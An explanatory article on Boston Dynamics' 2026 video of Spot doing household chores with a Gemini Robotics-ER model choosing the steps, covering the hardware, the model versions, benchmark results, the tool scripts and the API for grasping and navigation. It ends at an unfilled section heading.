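# Boston Dynamics' "To Do List" video: Spot doing household chores with Google's Gemini Robotics

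## What does the video show?

On 14 April 2026, the robotics company Boston Dynamics published a video on YouTube called "The To Do List with Spot". Spot, the company's four-legged robot, reads a list of chores from a whiteboard and works through them in a house. It puts shoes on a rack, throws away empty cans, collects laundry, looks at a mousetrap and finally takes a dog for a walk. A model from Google DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory, chose the robot's steps, at least in the tidying that Boston Dynamics' engineers have described. The video is about two minutes long, according to QOSHE's *(VIDEO) Boston Dynamics Spot Robot Masters To-Do List with Google Gemini AI* (2026), a reprint of an International Business Times article.

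### The robot, the companies and the model

Spot is about as big as a large dog. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Specifications* lists it as 1.1 meters long, 61 centimeters tall at its usual walking height, and 33.8 kilograms with the battery, which typically lasts about 90 minutes. Two cameras at the front, one on each side and one at the rear give it a 360-degree view, and five pairs of depth cameras measure the distance to obstacles up to about two meters away. Customers mostly use Spot to inspect equipment at factories, power plants and construction sites.

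The basic Spot can't pick things up, so for the chores it carried an optional arm. The data sheet, Boston Dynamics' *Spot Arm* (2020), lists six degrees of freedom plus a gripper, a fully extended length of 98 centimeters and a maximum reach of 1.8 meters above the floor. When extended half a meter, the arm can hold 5 kilograms continuously, far more than a shoe weighs. The gripper opens to 17.5 centimeters and contains a color camera, which lets the robot look closely at what it is about to grasp.

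Google once owned Boston Dynamics and sold it to SoftBank, and nearly a decade later, in January 2026, Google and Boston Dynamics announced that they would work together again (Crowe, 2026, *Boston Dynamics, Google reunite on next-gen Atlas humanoid*). That agreement concerned Atlas, Boston Dynamics' human-shaped robot, and not Spot. The South Korean carmaker Hyundai Motor Group had acquired Boston Dynamics in 2021, and Boston Dynamics named Hyundai as its majority shareholder when it announced the partnership.

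In early 2021, when Spot's arm was new, a video showed the robot picking up trash, straightening a living room, opening doors, operating switches and valves, and tending a garden (Boing Boing, 2021). Programmers produced that behavior through Spot's application programming interface (API), the set of commands that outside software can use to direct the robot. Spot could therefore already do much of what it physically does in the 2026 video in 2021, and the difference between the two videos is how the robot gets its instructions.

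Developers ordinarily write out each step of a task in advance. In a Boston Dynamics post, *Tools for Your To Do List with Spot and Gemini Robotics*, Spot engineers Issac Ross and Nikhil Devraj explain that they instead let a model from DeepMind's Gemini Robotics-ER line choose the sequence of steps. They give the version as 1.5, though much of the press named 1.6. "ER" stands for embodied reasoning, DeepMind's term for reasoning about where things are in a physical scene, what to do next, and whether a step worked. The model is a vision-language model (VLM), which takes in images and text and answers in text. Given a photograph of a hallway, such a model can write that there are two shoes to the left of the door, but it can't fetch them itself.

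The model controls Spot through tools, which are short scripts that it can call by name and that turn its requests into API commands. Ross and Devraj limited the tools to a handful of actions: going from one location to another, taking pictures, identifying objects, grasping them and putting them somewhere else. Spot's existing software still handled walking, finding a path and moving the arm. Most of the chores in the video consist of the same few actions in a different order.

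### The chores, in order

Spot first has to find the writing on a whiteboard in a camera image, make out the handwriting and treat the text as a set of requests. The video then shows it doing what the list asks. Ross and Devraj confirm that the instructions were handwritten on the day of the demonstration, and they add that the model has no information about the specific tasks until the robot powers on. If so, the reading was more than staging, because the model had to get the chores from somewhere. The Asia Business Daily's *Boston Dynamics Unveils Spot Demonstration Video Featuring Gemini Integration*, produced with the help of AI translation, instead describes a chalkboard and has Spot responding to "verbal commands". The engineers' account is the better guide because they built the system.

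Spot's next chore is putting shoes on a rack. Ross and Devraj give "Make sure all of the shoes at the front door are on the shoe ..." as an example of their simple written instructions, and it is the only one they quote in full. It specifies the result but not the movements needed, the number of shoes, where they are, or which are already on the rack. Spot has to find the shoes, grasp them one after another, carry them over and set them on the rack, and the word "all" implies checking at the end for any that remain. The Asia Business Daily's *From Organizing Shoes to Walking the Dog*, which has the fullest description of the video, describes the robot taking shoes scattered at the entrance and putting them in the rack. QOSHE goes a little further and describes it as "neatly arranging" them.

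Spot then picks up empty cans and drops them in a bin. As with the shoes, it has to find, grasp and place each object, but the cans are smaller and more rigid. Placing them is probably easier, since a can may fall into a bin at any angle while a shoe has to come to rest on a shelf. The Asia Business Daily and QOSHE call the container a trash bin, whereas The Independent's *Robot dog can now read and reason after AI upgrade* (2026) describes the task as recycling. Both descriptions may well refer to the same container.

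Spot gathers clothes from the floor and puts them in a laundry basket. The engineers discuss shoes and soda cans but not clothes, so the difficulty of this chore has to be inferred from the task itself. A shirt on the floor has no fixed outline, so the model must recognize it as clothing in whatever shape it lands, and the gripper has to close on loose fabric. But Spot can grab the shirt almost anywhere, and a basket, like a bin, leaves plenty of room for error. da Costa's *Boston Dynamics’ Spot Can Now Read Handwritten Notes and Act on Them* lists this chore as "sorting laundry", which would be considerably harder because it involves decisions about colors or owners. The fuller descriptions mention only gathering the clothes into one basket.

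The fourth chore is an inspection and requires no lifting. Spot checks a mousetrap under a piece of furniture "for any dead rodents", as The Independent puts it. The robot must get a camera to where the trap is visible, and the model must then judge from the picture whether the trap has caught anything. Spot's body is at least 52 centimeters high when it walks, too tall to fit under most furniture, so it presumably looks in from outside, either with its low front cameras or by lowering the gripper. The press descriptions mention the check but not what the trap contained or how Spot reported the result. Of all the chores on the list, this is the closest to Spot's regular inspection work, where checking a gauge behind a pipe poses much the same problem.

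Somebody then adds "walking the dog" to the list, and Spot goes outdoors, takes hold of a leash and walks a real dog, according to The Asia Business Daily. The newspaper is Korean, so its English phrase may not match the words on the board. Ross and Devraj do not mention the dog in their account. Unlike the shoes, cans and shirts in the earlier chores, a dog moves on its own and can pull on the leash, so Spot has to keep its grip and footing against a force it does not control.

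The video ends with a humorous scene in which Spot tries to play fetch with a dog in the snow. The Independent describes the robot "throwing balls for it to chase", while da Costa mentions tennis balls and more than one dog. Only The Asia Business Daily reports how the dog responds: it stares back blankly. Unlike the indoor chores, the scene requires Spot to throw.

### The inspection video and the announcements of the same day

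Boston Dynamics released a second video alongside the chores video, set at an industrial site. In it, Spot detects water pooling on the floor and issues a warning, and checks a temperature on command. The second video comes from a different project, and treating the two as one has caused a good deal of confusion in the coverage.

AIVI-Learning is a visual inspection service that Boston Dynamics sells as part of Orbit, its software platform for Spot. According to The Robot Report's *Boston Dynamics and Google Deepmind are using Gemini to make Spot smarter* (2026), the company announced on 14 April that the service now used Google's Gemini models, including Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, which DeepMind released the same day. The service examines the images that Spot collects on its rounds. Boston Dynamics' announcement lists reading gauges, counting pallets, detecting puddles and estimating how full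 a sight glass is (a small window that shows the level of liquid in a tank or pipe). Customers enrolled in AIVI-Learning had been using the new version since 8 April, six days before the video appeared.

A product for industrial customers, a new DeepMind model and a film about housework were all released on the same day, each linked to the names Spot and Gemini. Inspection requires the model to interpret a picture, while the chores also require it to decide what the robot should do next and the robot to move objects. Reliably detecting a puddle on the floor is no evidence that the same robot can put a shoe on a rack, and customers could buy only the inspection capability. da Costa nevertheless credits AIVI-Learning with reading the handwritten list and throwing the tennis balls. eWeek's *Google, Boston Dynamics Teach Robot Dog ‘Spot’ to See, Think, and Act* (2026) separates the two more clearly,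 presenting the household scenes as a demonstration and heavy industry as the primary focus, although it too connects the scenes with the newer model.

### How the companies and the press described it

The people closest to the project made the most modest claims about it. Ross and Devraj trace the demonstration to an internal hackathon in 2025 and call the result "still an experimental step and not a hardened application". They are enthusiastic about where it might lead, especially the prospect of engineers setting goals in ordinary language and leaving the detailed code to the model. In a post on X on 16 April, Google DeepMind (2026) said the models gave Spot a better understanding of the space around it and the objects in it, and let the robot "follow simple commands", such as tidying a room.

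Marco da Silva, Boston Dynamics' general manager of Spot, made a bolder claim about the robot's work at industrial sites. He said that new capabilities, namely instrument reading and more reliable task reasoning, would let Spot react to real-world challenges "completely autonomously". The Independent printed the remark in an article that opens with a robot able to do household chores "independently", so a reader would naturally take it as a comment on the housework.

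Other press coverage was even more enthusiastic. Da Costa compared Spot to a "surprisingly capable intern" and wrote about robots that think. QOSHE's article reports that Boston Dynamics presented the demonstration as a controlled research showcase, not a feature that anyone could buy, but ends by suggesting that the age of helpful household robots "may be closer than ever".

Ross and Devraj wrote that "in many respects" the model was identical to an operator who drives Spot with its tablet controller. They meant that the model, like an operator, picked the target and gave the high-level command, and Spot's own software worked out the details. The Independent reported that Boston Dynamics had called the integration "identical" to manual control, leaving out "in many respects". Without that phrase, the comparison reads like a claim that the model drives Spot as well as a person would, which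 the engineers did not make.

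## Which AI model was choosing the steps?

Spot tidied up using Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind released in September 2025. The Independent named version 1.6 instead, and da Costa credited it with the robot's spatial reasoning and multi-step planning. In their post for Boston Dynamics, Ross and Devraj link the tidying of shoes and soda cans to 1.5. They mention 1.6 only near the end, as the model behind the company's inspection service. Because they name both versions and link them to different systems, 1.5 is unlikely to be a typing error.

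The dates fit the two engineers' account but would not settle the matter alone. The demonstration grew out of a 2025 hackathon. *Gemini Robotics 1.5 brings AI agents into the physical world* (Parada, 2025) announced version 1.5 on 25 September 2025, and that was the newest public version until 14 April 2026. The last scene of the video has snow in it, so Boston Dynamics probably filmed at least that part in winter. However, the company's customers were using 1.6 by 8 April, so it had that version before the public did. It had also been given early access before, since *Gemini 2.5 for robotics and embodied intelligence* (Graesser and Xia, 2025) named it among DeepMind's "trusted testers" in June 2025. Boston Dynamics could therefore have filmed with an early copy of 1.6, and the engineers' word is the best evidence that it did not.

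DeepMind has since introduced a successor to both versions. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) presented it on 30 July 2026, along with a new demonstration in which Spot fetches popcorn. Google's developer documentation, *Gemini Robotics ER*, now lists 1.6 as shut down.

### How version 1.6 got into the story

Graesser and Xu (2026) announced the new model in *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* on the day the video was released, with Spot as their main example of a robot that could use it. They wrote that the idea of having the model read instruments came from working with Boston Dynamics, and they quoted da Silva on Spot's autonomy. Boston Dynamics' own announcement that day, about its inspection service, also named 1.6. A journalist with the video and both announcements would have seen only one version number. Ross and Devraj call the video "recent", which suggests that they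 published their explanation afterwards, probably too late for the first articles.

Version 1.6 went into that service, AIVI-Learning. According to Boston Dynamics, the models run on its servers, so customers did not have to install anything, and it can replace a model later without interrupting the service. The company added support for gauges and promised better accuracy on levers, digital displays and "5S" checks, which test whether a workplace is tidy and everything is in its place. It published no accuracy figures for any of these. Customers can now read the steps the model took to reach an answer. They must share their data with Boston Dynamics, which uses it to train and improve the models.

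DeepMind's models may have reached Spot's customers even earlier. A press article quoted on Boston Dynamics' media page dates the first software updates with Gemini Robotics-ER to 2025, and reports that Spot's inspections led to 72 work orders at the tire maker Michelin. If the article is right, the news in April was a better model and a longer list of inspections. Either way, AIVI-Learning has a record with paying customers, and a reader who assumes that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 is the model in the video may wrongly apply that record to the housework.

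### What goes in and what comes out

Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5*, lists text, images and video as inputs the model accepts. The model outputs only text, but it can write that text in a fixed format that other software converts into something a robot can use. For example, two numbers can mark a point in an image, four can mark the edges of a box around an object, and a tool call contains a tool's name and the details it needs, such as which object to pick up.

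Byrne and Xia (2025), in *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5*, explain that the first number in a point is its distance from the top of the image and the second is its distance from the left edge, both on a scale from 0 to 1000 regardless of the image's size. In a sample answer from Google's *Spatial reasoning*, a guide that uses the same format with a newer model, a small banana is at [376, 508], which is somewhat above the middle of the picture and almost exactly halfway across.

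The same method works for the shoes by the door. Suppose that Spot takes a picture of the hallway 1,600 pixels wide and 1,200 pixels high, and that the software asks the model to point to every shoe on the floor near the front door. The answer might look like this (the numbers are invented):

`[{"point": [750, 320], "label": "left sneaker"}, {"point": [775, 410], "label": "right sneaker"}]`

The software finds the left sneaker 900 pixels from the top of the image (750 thousandths of the height) and 512 pixels from the left (320 thousandths of the width). That pixel gives the sneaker's direction from the camera but not its distance, which a depth sensor can supply. Together, the direction and distance give a position in the room that the robot can walk to and reach for. Byrne and Xia describe this combination of image points and 3D sensors for robots in general. Ross and Devraj write only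 that the objects the model identified "became the reference points" for Spot's navigation and manipulation, so it is an inference that Spot received points in exactly this form.

The model contributes here by choosing the right pixels. Conventional software that detects shoes would mark every shoe in the picture, including those already on the rack. A model that also takes the sentence as input can leave those out, and a developer can change the selection by changing the sentence. Boxes are useful for marking destinations. Byrne and Xia ask the model for a box showing where a mug should go to make a cup of coffee, and finding a free space on a shoe rack is much the same problem.

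A wrong point in this format looks just like a right one. Byrne and Xia illustrate the risk by asking the model to point to the dish soap, the faucet, a rice cooker and a unicorn in a photograph of a kitchen. Their prompt tells the model to include only objects that are in the image, which they say prevents it from returning a point for the unicorn. If it did return one for a missing object, the software would convert that point into a position in the room like any other, and the robot might reach for an empty patch of floor.

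### Version 1.5 as of 2025

DeepMind's technical report, the Gemini Robotics Team's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), covers two models with similar names. Gemini Robotics 1.5, without "ER", is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns images and instructions directly into robot movements. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 is the planner. In DeepMind's experiments, it divided a task into steps, passed each one to the VLA and judged when it was finished. Boston Dynamics used the planner with Spot's existing software instead of the VLA. The planner's scores on images are therefore relevant to the video, but DeepMind's results for whole tasks come from a different combination of software on different robots.

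The broadest of those scores combines 15 academic benchmarks, with half the weight on spatial tasks such as pointing and half on questions about images and videos. Google DeepMind reports 62.8 for ER 1.5, 60.6 for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 59.3 for its own Gemini 2.5 Pro. ER 1.5 is specialized for robots, but it beat GPT-5, a general-purpose model, by only 2.2 points. This suggests that a good general model of 2025 might have planned the chores in the video almost as well, although nobody has published such a comparison on Spot.

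The team used five benchmarks to test pointing alone, and ER 1.5 did better than GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and its own predecessor. Some questions depend on spatial relations, such as pointing to the space to the left of a cup. A point counts as correct if it falls anywhere inside the outline of the right object, and in counting tasks the final number also has to be right. This standard is fairly lenient for a robot, since a point on the tip of a shoelace would pass even though it is a poor place to grip. But Spot's own software plans the grasp, so a point somewhere on the shoe may well be enough.

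The team also tested success detection, in which the model looks at camera images and an instruction and answers whether the robot has completed the task. In the offline version, the model could take as long as it needed. In the real-time version, the team ran it on recordings of robots at five frames per second and included its delay in the grading, so a slow model was graded on an answer about a moment that had already passed. They found that models were often too slow for this to work well. A delay should matter little for a shoe sitting on the rack, but far more for something that moves on its own, like the dog.

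ER 1.5 can write out its reasoning before it answers, and developers can limit how long that reasoning is. In the team's tests, longer reasoning improved scores more on questions about images and videos than on pointing, so planning a cleanup may need a different setting from finding a can. Ross and Devraj do not mention which setting they used.

The technical report also describes a failure, which the team found with an automated system that searches for requests likely to mislead the model. One request was for green kettle chips with sea salt and vinegar. The picture contained a green bag of jalapeño chips, and the model pointed to that. A household instruction can go wrong in the same way if it names an object that isn't there while something similar is in view.

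### What DeepMind measured for 1.5 and 1.6

Graesser and Xu compared 1.5 and 1.6 with Gemini 3.0 Flash, a general-purpose model, on four tests. In the pointing test, a model marks the requested objects in an image. In the examples, it must also count them and leave out any that are absent. In single-view success detection, the model judges from one camera whether a task is complete. In multi-view success detection, it uses several cameras, such as one overhead and one on the robot's wrist, and each picture alone may not show enough. In instrument reading, the model reads the value on a pressure gauge, a level indicator or a digital display.

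Version 1.6 had the highest score on all four. The announcement's text gives exact figures only for instrument reading: 23% for version 1.5, 67% for Gemini 3.0 Flash and 86% for version 1.6. Version 1.6 reached 93% with agentic vision, a technique in which the model writes and runs small programs that enlarge the dial and calculate the reading from the positions of the needle and the marks. For example, if the needle is two-fifths of the way from 40 to 60, the reading is 40 + 0.4 × 20 = 48.

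Figures for two of the other tests come from a weaker source, Jules's blog post *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, which has an "AI Writer" byline. It reports a rise from 61% to 80% in pointing and from 74% to 84% in multi-view success detection. These figures are plausible but best treated as approximate, because the post makes at least one mistake about the same announcement. It says 1.5 pointed to both a wheelbarrow and a drill that were not in a test picture, whereas Graesser and Xu mention only the wheelbarrow.

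That picture of tools shows the difference better than the percentages do. Version 1.6 correctly marked two hammers, one pair of scissors, one paintbrush and six pairs of pliers. Version 1.5 miscounted the hammers and paintbrushes, missed the scissors, was imprecise on the pliers and marked the nonexistent wheelbarrow. Gemini 3.0 Flash came close to 1.6. If a robot told to put away all the shoes made errors like version 1.5's, it would leave a shoe behind or go after one that does not exist. However, a hallway with a few shoes is an easier picture, and DeepMind chose the tools picture to show off the newer model.

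Some of these scores can't be compared with each other. Graesser and Xu point out that the single-view and multi-view tests use different examples, so a higher score on one does not mean that the number of cameras made the task easier. In their overview chart of the four tests, the instrument-reading scores for 1.6 and Gemini 3.0 Flash include the use of agentic vision, which 1.5 does not support. Of the 70 points between 1.5's 23% and 1.6's 93%, 63 come from the better model and 7 from agentic vision. The 62.8 from 2025 can't be compared with any of the 2026 percentages, because it averages a different set of tests.

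The published gains of 1.6 do not apply to the model in the video, which was 1.5. The 93% is 1.6's score on reading instruments, a task Spot did not perform in the household scenes, and 1.5 misread about three instruments in four. A model that was bad at reading gauges could still direct a robot that put shoes on a rack, presumably because the two jobs require different things. To read a gauge, a model has to measure small distances between a needle and printed marks and then work out a number. To get a shoe onto a rack, it has to choose the right object and a sensible next step. The result then depends on whether the gripper grasps and holds the shoe, which none of the four tests measures.

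Pointing and success detection are more relevant to the chores, since Spot must find each object and the model should detect when one has ended up in the wrong place. If the blog's figures are roughly right, 1.5 failed about two in five pointing questions and about one in four multi-view judgments in DeepMind's tests. Those rates don't directly predict how often Spot would fail at a chore, because the test questions may be harder than finding objects in a hallway, and a robot can take another picture and try again. The mousetrap check is the only chore that a better inspection model would obviously help with.

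## How does a line on the whiteboard become a movement?

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 can read a chore from a photograph of a whiteboard, but it outputs only text. Boston Dynamics engineers Ross and Devraj describe a system with three layers of software that turns this text into movement. The model is the top layer and selects Spot's next action. The middle layer is a set of tools that the engineers wrote with Spot's software development kit (SDK), a collection of code, documentation and examples for outside developers. The bottom layer is Spot's existing software for walking, finding its way and moving its arm.

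Each layer leaves details to the one below. To have Spot pick up a shoe, the model names the tool and indicates which object to pick up. The script converts this into a command that Spot's API accepts, sends it and waits for the result. Spot's own software then works out where to stand, how to angle the gripper and how to move each joint.

The middle layer was the new part, since the model and the robot's software already existed. In a post on X, Google DeepMind (2026) called this layer a "bridge" that let the model "move freely, take photos, and grab things". "Freely" overstates it, because the engineers' own list only has Spot going from one location to another.

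### The tools and their replies

The engineers told the model that it could control a mobile robot with cameras and an arm through a fixed set of tools. Their instructions to the model include the tool names GoTo, TakePicture and PutDown. The engineers also mention a "pickup" command, written here as PickUp. Identifying objects is on their list of permitted actions too, but it may not have had its own script. In their description of picking up shoes, the model requests an image, identifies the shoes in it and then calls the pickup command.

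Ordinary code recognizes each tool call in the model's output and runs the matching script. It then passes the script's response back to the model, which uses it to choose the next call.

In 2023 Boston Dynamics tried a looser arrangement on a Spot that worked as a tour guide. The developers prompted ChatGPT as though it were writing the next line of a Python program, and ran whatever it wrote. Comments in English explained the available commands, and the model also had a map with a one-line description of each location. A model that is given a few named tools instead has less to write and can make fewer kinds of mistakes.

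The model has more to work out when its tools do less. Graesser and Xia gave Gemini 2.5 commands for a robot arm, including one that moved the gripper to exact coordinates. To put a banana in a bowl, the model had to calculate a height for releasing it. It added 3 centimeters to the bowl's position so that the banana would not end up "through the table". With a tool like PutDown, the script can do that arithmetic.

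Ross and Devraj quote two replies from their tools, "I picked up the object" and "I can't pick up something while my hand is full." The second reply gives the model a reason it can act on, which a bare error code might not. Boston Dynamics' *Protocol Documentation*, the reference for Spot's API, lists a true-or-false value for whether the gripper is holding an item, and the robot usually detects this automatically. The script probably checks that value before it tries to grasp anything. The value doesn't identify the item, so a script that relied on it would also report success if Spot had picked up a slipper instead of a sneaker.

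### Program logic in plain English

The engineers published the full description that the model received for one tool, TakePicture, which takes a picture with a specified camera. According to the description, after going somewhere with GoTo, the model should "always start by taking a picture with the gripper camera", since that is the most informative one. If Spot arrives with an object already in its gripper, the model can call PutDown immediately or search the area with either front camera. However, the front cameras are low to the ground and "won't give you useful information" for putting something on an elevated surface.

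The warning is needed because Spot's front cameras are on its body, which is lower than an ordinary table, so they capture the table's edge and underside but not the free space on top. The arm can lift the gripper camera above the table and point it down. According to Boston Dynamics' *Impact people-centric environments with the Spot Arm*, that camera has 4K resolution and a light beside it. The prompt doesn't include a reason for the model to stop using the gripper camera once Spot is holding something, but the object probably blocks the view.

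A programmer would normally write these rules as branches: if the gripper is empty, use its camera; if it is full and the destination is low, use a front camera or put the object down; if it is full and the destination is high, put the object down without looking. The last two branches depend on whether the destination is high. Spot has no sensor that detects this for "the shoe rack" or "the kitchen table", so the programmer would have to store a height for every destination. The model can judge the height from what it has learned about furniture or from an earlier picture, so the engineers only had to tell it what the front cameras can't see, without describing Spot's body or arm in detail.

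English is also less exact than code. The prompt uses the word "always" and then gives an exception. A person easily understands this, and the model has to as well, but nothing guarantees that it will. If it requests an image from the gripper camera while Spot is holding a shoe, it may just get a close-up of the shoe. A check inside a script runs every time, whereas the model may not follow an instruction in a prompt, and the engineers had to reword theirs until the behavior was right.

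### One shoe in six calls

The following trace is a reconstruction, because the engineers published neither a log nor the exact format of their calls. The place names, coordinates and most of the replies are invented, but the order of the steps follows the engineers' description and the TakePicture prompt. The chore, moving the shoes at the front door onto the shoe rack, is their example.

1. `GoTo("front door")`. The model has the instruction and the descriptions of its tools, but no picture of the shoes. It outputs the name of a place. The script finds that place on Spot's map and orders the robot to walk there, then replies, "I have arrived at the front door."

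2. `TakePicture("gripper")`. Spot's gripper is empty, so the model follows the general rule and asks for the gripper camera. The script fetches an image and keeps a record of where the camera was when it took it. The model receives the photograph, which shows two sneakers on the floor.

3. `PickUp([750, 320])`. The model finds the left sneaker in the photograph and outputs a point on it. The script converts the point into a pixel and requests a grasp there. Spot steps closer, reaches down and closes the gripper, and the script replies, "I picked up the object."

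4. `GoTo("shoe rack")`. The model has no new image at this stage and relies on the reply to conclude that Spot has the shoe. The script moves the arm into a carrying position and sends Spot to the rack. It replies that Spot has arrived.

5. `TakePicture("front left")`. Spot is now holding something, so the model may either put it down or look around with a front camera. A shoe rack is usually low enough for a front camera to be useful. The script returns a photograph in which the bottom shelf has a gap.

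6. `PutDown([610, 540])`. The model outputs a point in the gap. The script works out where that point is in the room, moves the arm there and opens the gripper. It replies, "I put down the object."

The model repeats these calls for each shoe. It can send Spot back to the door for another picture each time, and it stops when the picture shows no more shoes. Three shoes would take 18 calls, plus a final GoTo and TakePicture to check for more, and a mistake could happen at any of the 20.

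The replies matter most when something goes wrong. Suppose after the third call, the model sends a command for Spot to pick up the right sneaker as well. The script rejects the command because Spot's hand is full, and the model can then send Spot to the rack first. If the grasp fails instead, the model can request a new picture and choose a different point. The engineers didn't have to write a separate sequence for either recovery.

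The trace also has pauses. The engineers say the model calls a tool, gets a reply and then adjusts, so Spot may well have stood still while the model worked out its next call. Hansen and Xu say the later Gemini Robotics ER 2 can plan the next step during a movement.

### From a point in a picture to a grasp

Boston Dynamics designed Spot's grasping command for a person with a tablet or a mouse. In *Grasping*, the company's example program for developers, the user clicks on an object in a camera image and Spot picks it up. A point chosen by the model can replace the click without changing the rest of the procedure.

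The API command that fits best is PickObjectInImage. It requires a pixel, the camera's position when the picture was taken, and calibration data that relate each pixel to a direction. According to Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services*, Spot's image service can supply the position data along with the pictures. Before calling the command, the script has to convert the model's point to pixels and swap the two numbers, because the API puts the horizontal position before the vertical one. Without the swap, Spot would go after something else. The left sneaker in the invented hallway picture, at [750, 320], becomes (512, 900).

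Spot's software then draws an imaginary line, or ray, from the camera through that pixel and out into the room. For a simple camera, the direction of the ray is

((x − cx) / f, (y − cy) / f, 1)

where (x, y) is the pixel, (cx, cy) is the center of the image and f is the focal length in pixels. The three numbers give the distance to the right, downward and forward. Suppose that the center is (800, 600) and f is 1,000. The sneaker's direction is then (−0.288, 0.3, 1), so for every meter forward, the ray goes about 29 centimeters to the left and 30 centimeters down. If the camera is looking straight ahead from a height of 60 centimeters, the ray reaches the floor 2 meters ahead and 58 centimeters to the left. It hits the sneaker slightly before that.

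The *Protocol Documentation* gives an example in which the ray extends 4 meters, well past the object, and Spot picks up the first thing the ray meets. The model therefore doesn't have to estimate how far away the shoe is. The command includes the camera's position when the picture was taken, so the point remains valid even if Spot has moved while the model was working. But if the shoe has moved, the ray would end at empty floor or at whatever is there now.

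By default, Spot then walks to the target and aims the gripper camera at it. Boston Dynamics' *Arm Services* specifies that the robot walks up to the object without stepping on it. The software then searches for a good grasp near the chosen point, and may shift the grasp a little unless the developer tells it not to.

Boston Dynamics' *Fetch Part 4*, a tutorial in which Spot picks up a dog toy, shows which choices remain for the developer. One setting ranges from 0, where Spot holds the object against the palm of the gripper, to 1, where it uses the fingertips. The tutorial uses 0.6 for the toy and recommends 0 for a bigger object like a shoe. It also limits Spot to grasps from above, within about 15 degrees of vertical, so that Spot will report finding no grasp rather than pick up the wrong thing.

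Cans may need different settings, because the *Protocol Documentation* advises against grasping a cup from above and a soda can has much the same shape. Ross and Devraj do not mention whether their script treated shoes and cans differently. The script could have left the choice of angle to Spot, which looks for a suitable one when the developer doesn't specify it.

While Spot is grasping, the tutorial's program checks its status about ten times a second until Spot reports success or failure. Possible failures include finding no workable grasp, not locating the object along the ray, and the object being too close to the edge of the gripper camera's view. A tool can reduce these to one sentence for the model. It may also have to handle details that aren't passed to the model. For example, Spot treats a grasped object as unsuitable for carrying by default, so the script may have to specify that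 the shoe can be carried.

The API has less support for putting things down. Boston Dynamics' (2022) file of grasping commands includes status messages for placing an object, such as success and failure, but its six commands only cover walking to objects and picking them up. The PutDown script probably combined more general commands, such as finding the position of a point in the room, moving the arm to it and opening the gripper. Those steps are enough to drop a can into a bin, but to set a shoe on a shelf, the script must also get the height right and keep the gripper clear of the shelf above.

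### From a place name to a walk

GoTo most likely relies on GraphNav, Spot's system for navigating with recorded maps. The engineers don't name it, but they describe the action as moving between locations, and the 2023 tour guide also used a map with descriptions of its locations. If they used GraphNav, Spot had a map of the house before it read the whiteboard. According to Boston Dynamics' *Autonomy Technical Summary*, a person must drive the robot through a building once to record the map.

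The map is a network of points and connections. According to Boston Dynamics' *Components of Navigation*, Spot creates a point, called a waypoint, about every 2 meters while recording. Each waypoint stores what the sensors detected there, and each connection stores how to get from one waypoint to the next. Every waypoint also has a name and a unique ID, as described in Boston Dynamics' *GraphNav Map Structure*. A script could therefore keep a short list that links "front door" to one waypoint and "shoe rack" to another.

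Before Spot can use the map, it needs a starting position. Developers often provide one by placing Spot near a printed marker that it saw during recording. Spot then compares its sensor data with the recorded data and updates its position at least twice a second, according to Boston Dynamics' *GraphNav Localization*. The script only has to send the destination in a NavigateTo command, and GraphNav chooses the route, as Boston Dynamics' *GraphNav Service* describes. Spot can walk around a chair in its path, but with the standard planner it stays within 1.5 meters of the recorded route, according to Boston Dynamics' *Spot Release Notes*.

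The map doesn't change after recording, so Spot can use it to reach the front door but not to find where the shoes are today. Spot also stops near its goal rather than exactly on it, according to Boston Dynamics' *GraphNav and Robot Locomotion*. For both reasons, the model needs a new picture after every walk before it can choose what to grasp.

GraphNav reports whether Spot has reached its goal, is stuck or is lost, and the script can pass this to the model as text. "Stuck" means that Spot has a reliable position estimate but is having trouble getting through. The robot keeps trying, so the script needs a rule for when to give up. "Lost" means that the position estimate is no longer reliable. GraphNav then won't navigate and doesn't recover by itself. None of the permitted actions sets a new position estimate, so a person has to do it unless the GoTo script can.

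### The same chore as a state machine

The usual alternative is a state machine, a program that lists every situation, or state, the robot can be in, what the robot does there, and which condition takes it to the next state. For the shoes, the states might be searching, grasping, carrying and placing. A successful grasp would lead to carrying, and a failed one back to searching. The program can have many branches, but a developer has to think of each one in advance.

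The dog-toy tutorial works much like this. Its program checks five cameras in a fixed order and repeats until it recognizes the toy. It then requests a grasp, notes whether the grasp worked and moves the arm into the carrying position. The next part of the tutorial adds a search for a person to bring the toy to. A developer who wanted Spot to tidy shoes instead would need different grasp settings, new code for the rack and software that recognizes shoes. Adding cans would require another recognizer and a rule that cans go in the bin. When the model chooses the order of steps, the developer can reuse the same tools and change the written instruction.

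Spot's regular missions also follow plans made in advance. They use behavior trees, in which each step returns a status of running, success or failure, and that status determines which branch comes next. This works well for an inspection that Spot repeats every day on the same route, but less well in a living room, where the objects on the floor differ each time.

A robot that uses a vision-language model can still need a state machine. In Hello Robot's *Stretch 4 Grasping Demo*, written for a different mobile robot, the model only finds the requested object in the image, and a state machine controls all of the robot's motions. Spot's model finds objects too, but it also decides whether to take another picture, walk somewhere or put something down, so it replaces the task program.

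The engineers let the model choose the order of the tool calls, but not the movements within each call. Every time the model calls PickUp, Spot goes through much the same stages of locating the object, approaching it, planning a grasp and closing the gripper. Leaving the order open saved the engineers a great deal of programming time, but they lost the ability to read through a state machine and test each path before the robot moves. The model's sequence of calls doesn't exist until the robot is at work.

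### What the model cannot do

Ross and Devraj write that the model "can't invent new capabilities" or control Spot beyond what the API allows. If it requested a tool called `OpenDoor`, Spot wouldn't move because no script has that name. The model also can't control individual joints, unlike a model trained to produce movements directly.

The tools restrict the model more than the API does. Spot's API includes commands for opening doors and for pressing on a surface while moving the arm, which is useful for wiping or drawing. It also has choreography functions for dancing and, with a special license, direct control of the joints. The engineers included none of these in the model's list of tools. If somebody had closed a door between the shoes and the rack, the robot would have been physically able to open it, but the model could not have commanded it to. The engineers expect adding tools to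 take little work. Throwing a ball isn't on the list either, so the scene at the end of the video must have involved something more than these five actions.

The engineers argue that these boundaries keep Spot's behavior predictable. The kinds of movement Spot can make are predictable, since each one comes from software that Boston Dynamics wrote, but what Spot does with them is less so. PickUp works on a phone as well as a shoe, and PutDown works over a trash bin as well as a rack. The engineers describe a script that checks whether the hand is full, but they mention no check on whether an object belongs where the model directs Spot to put it.

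## How much of the work did people do?

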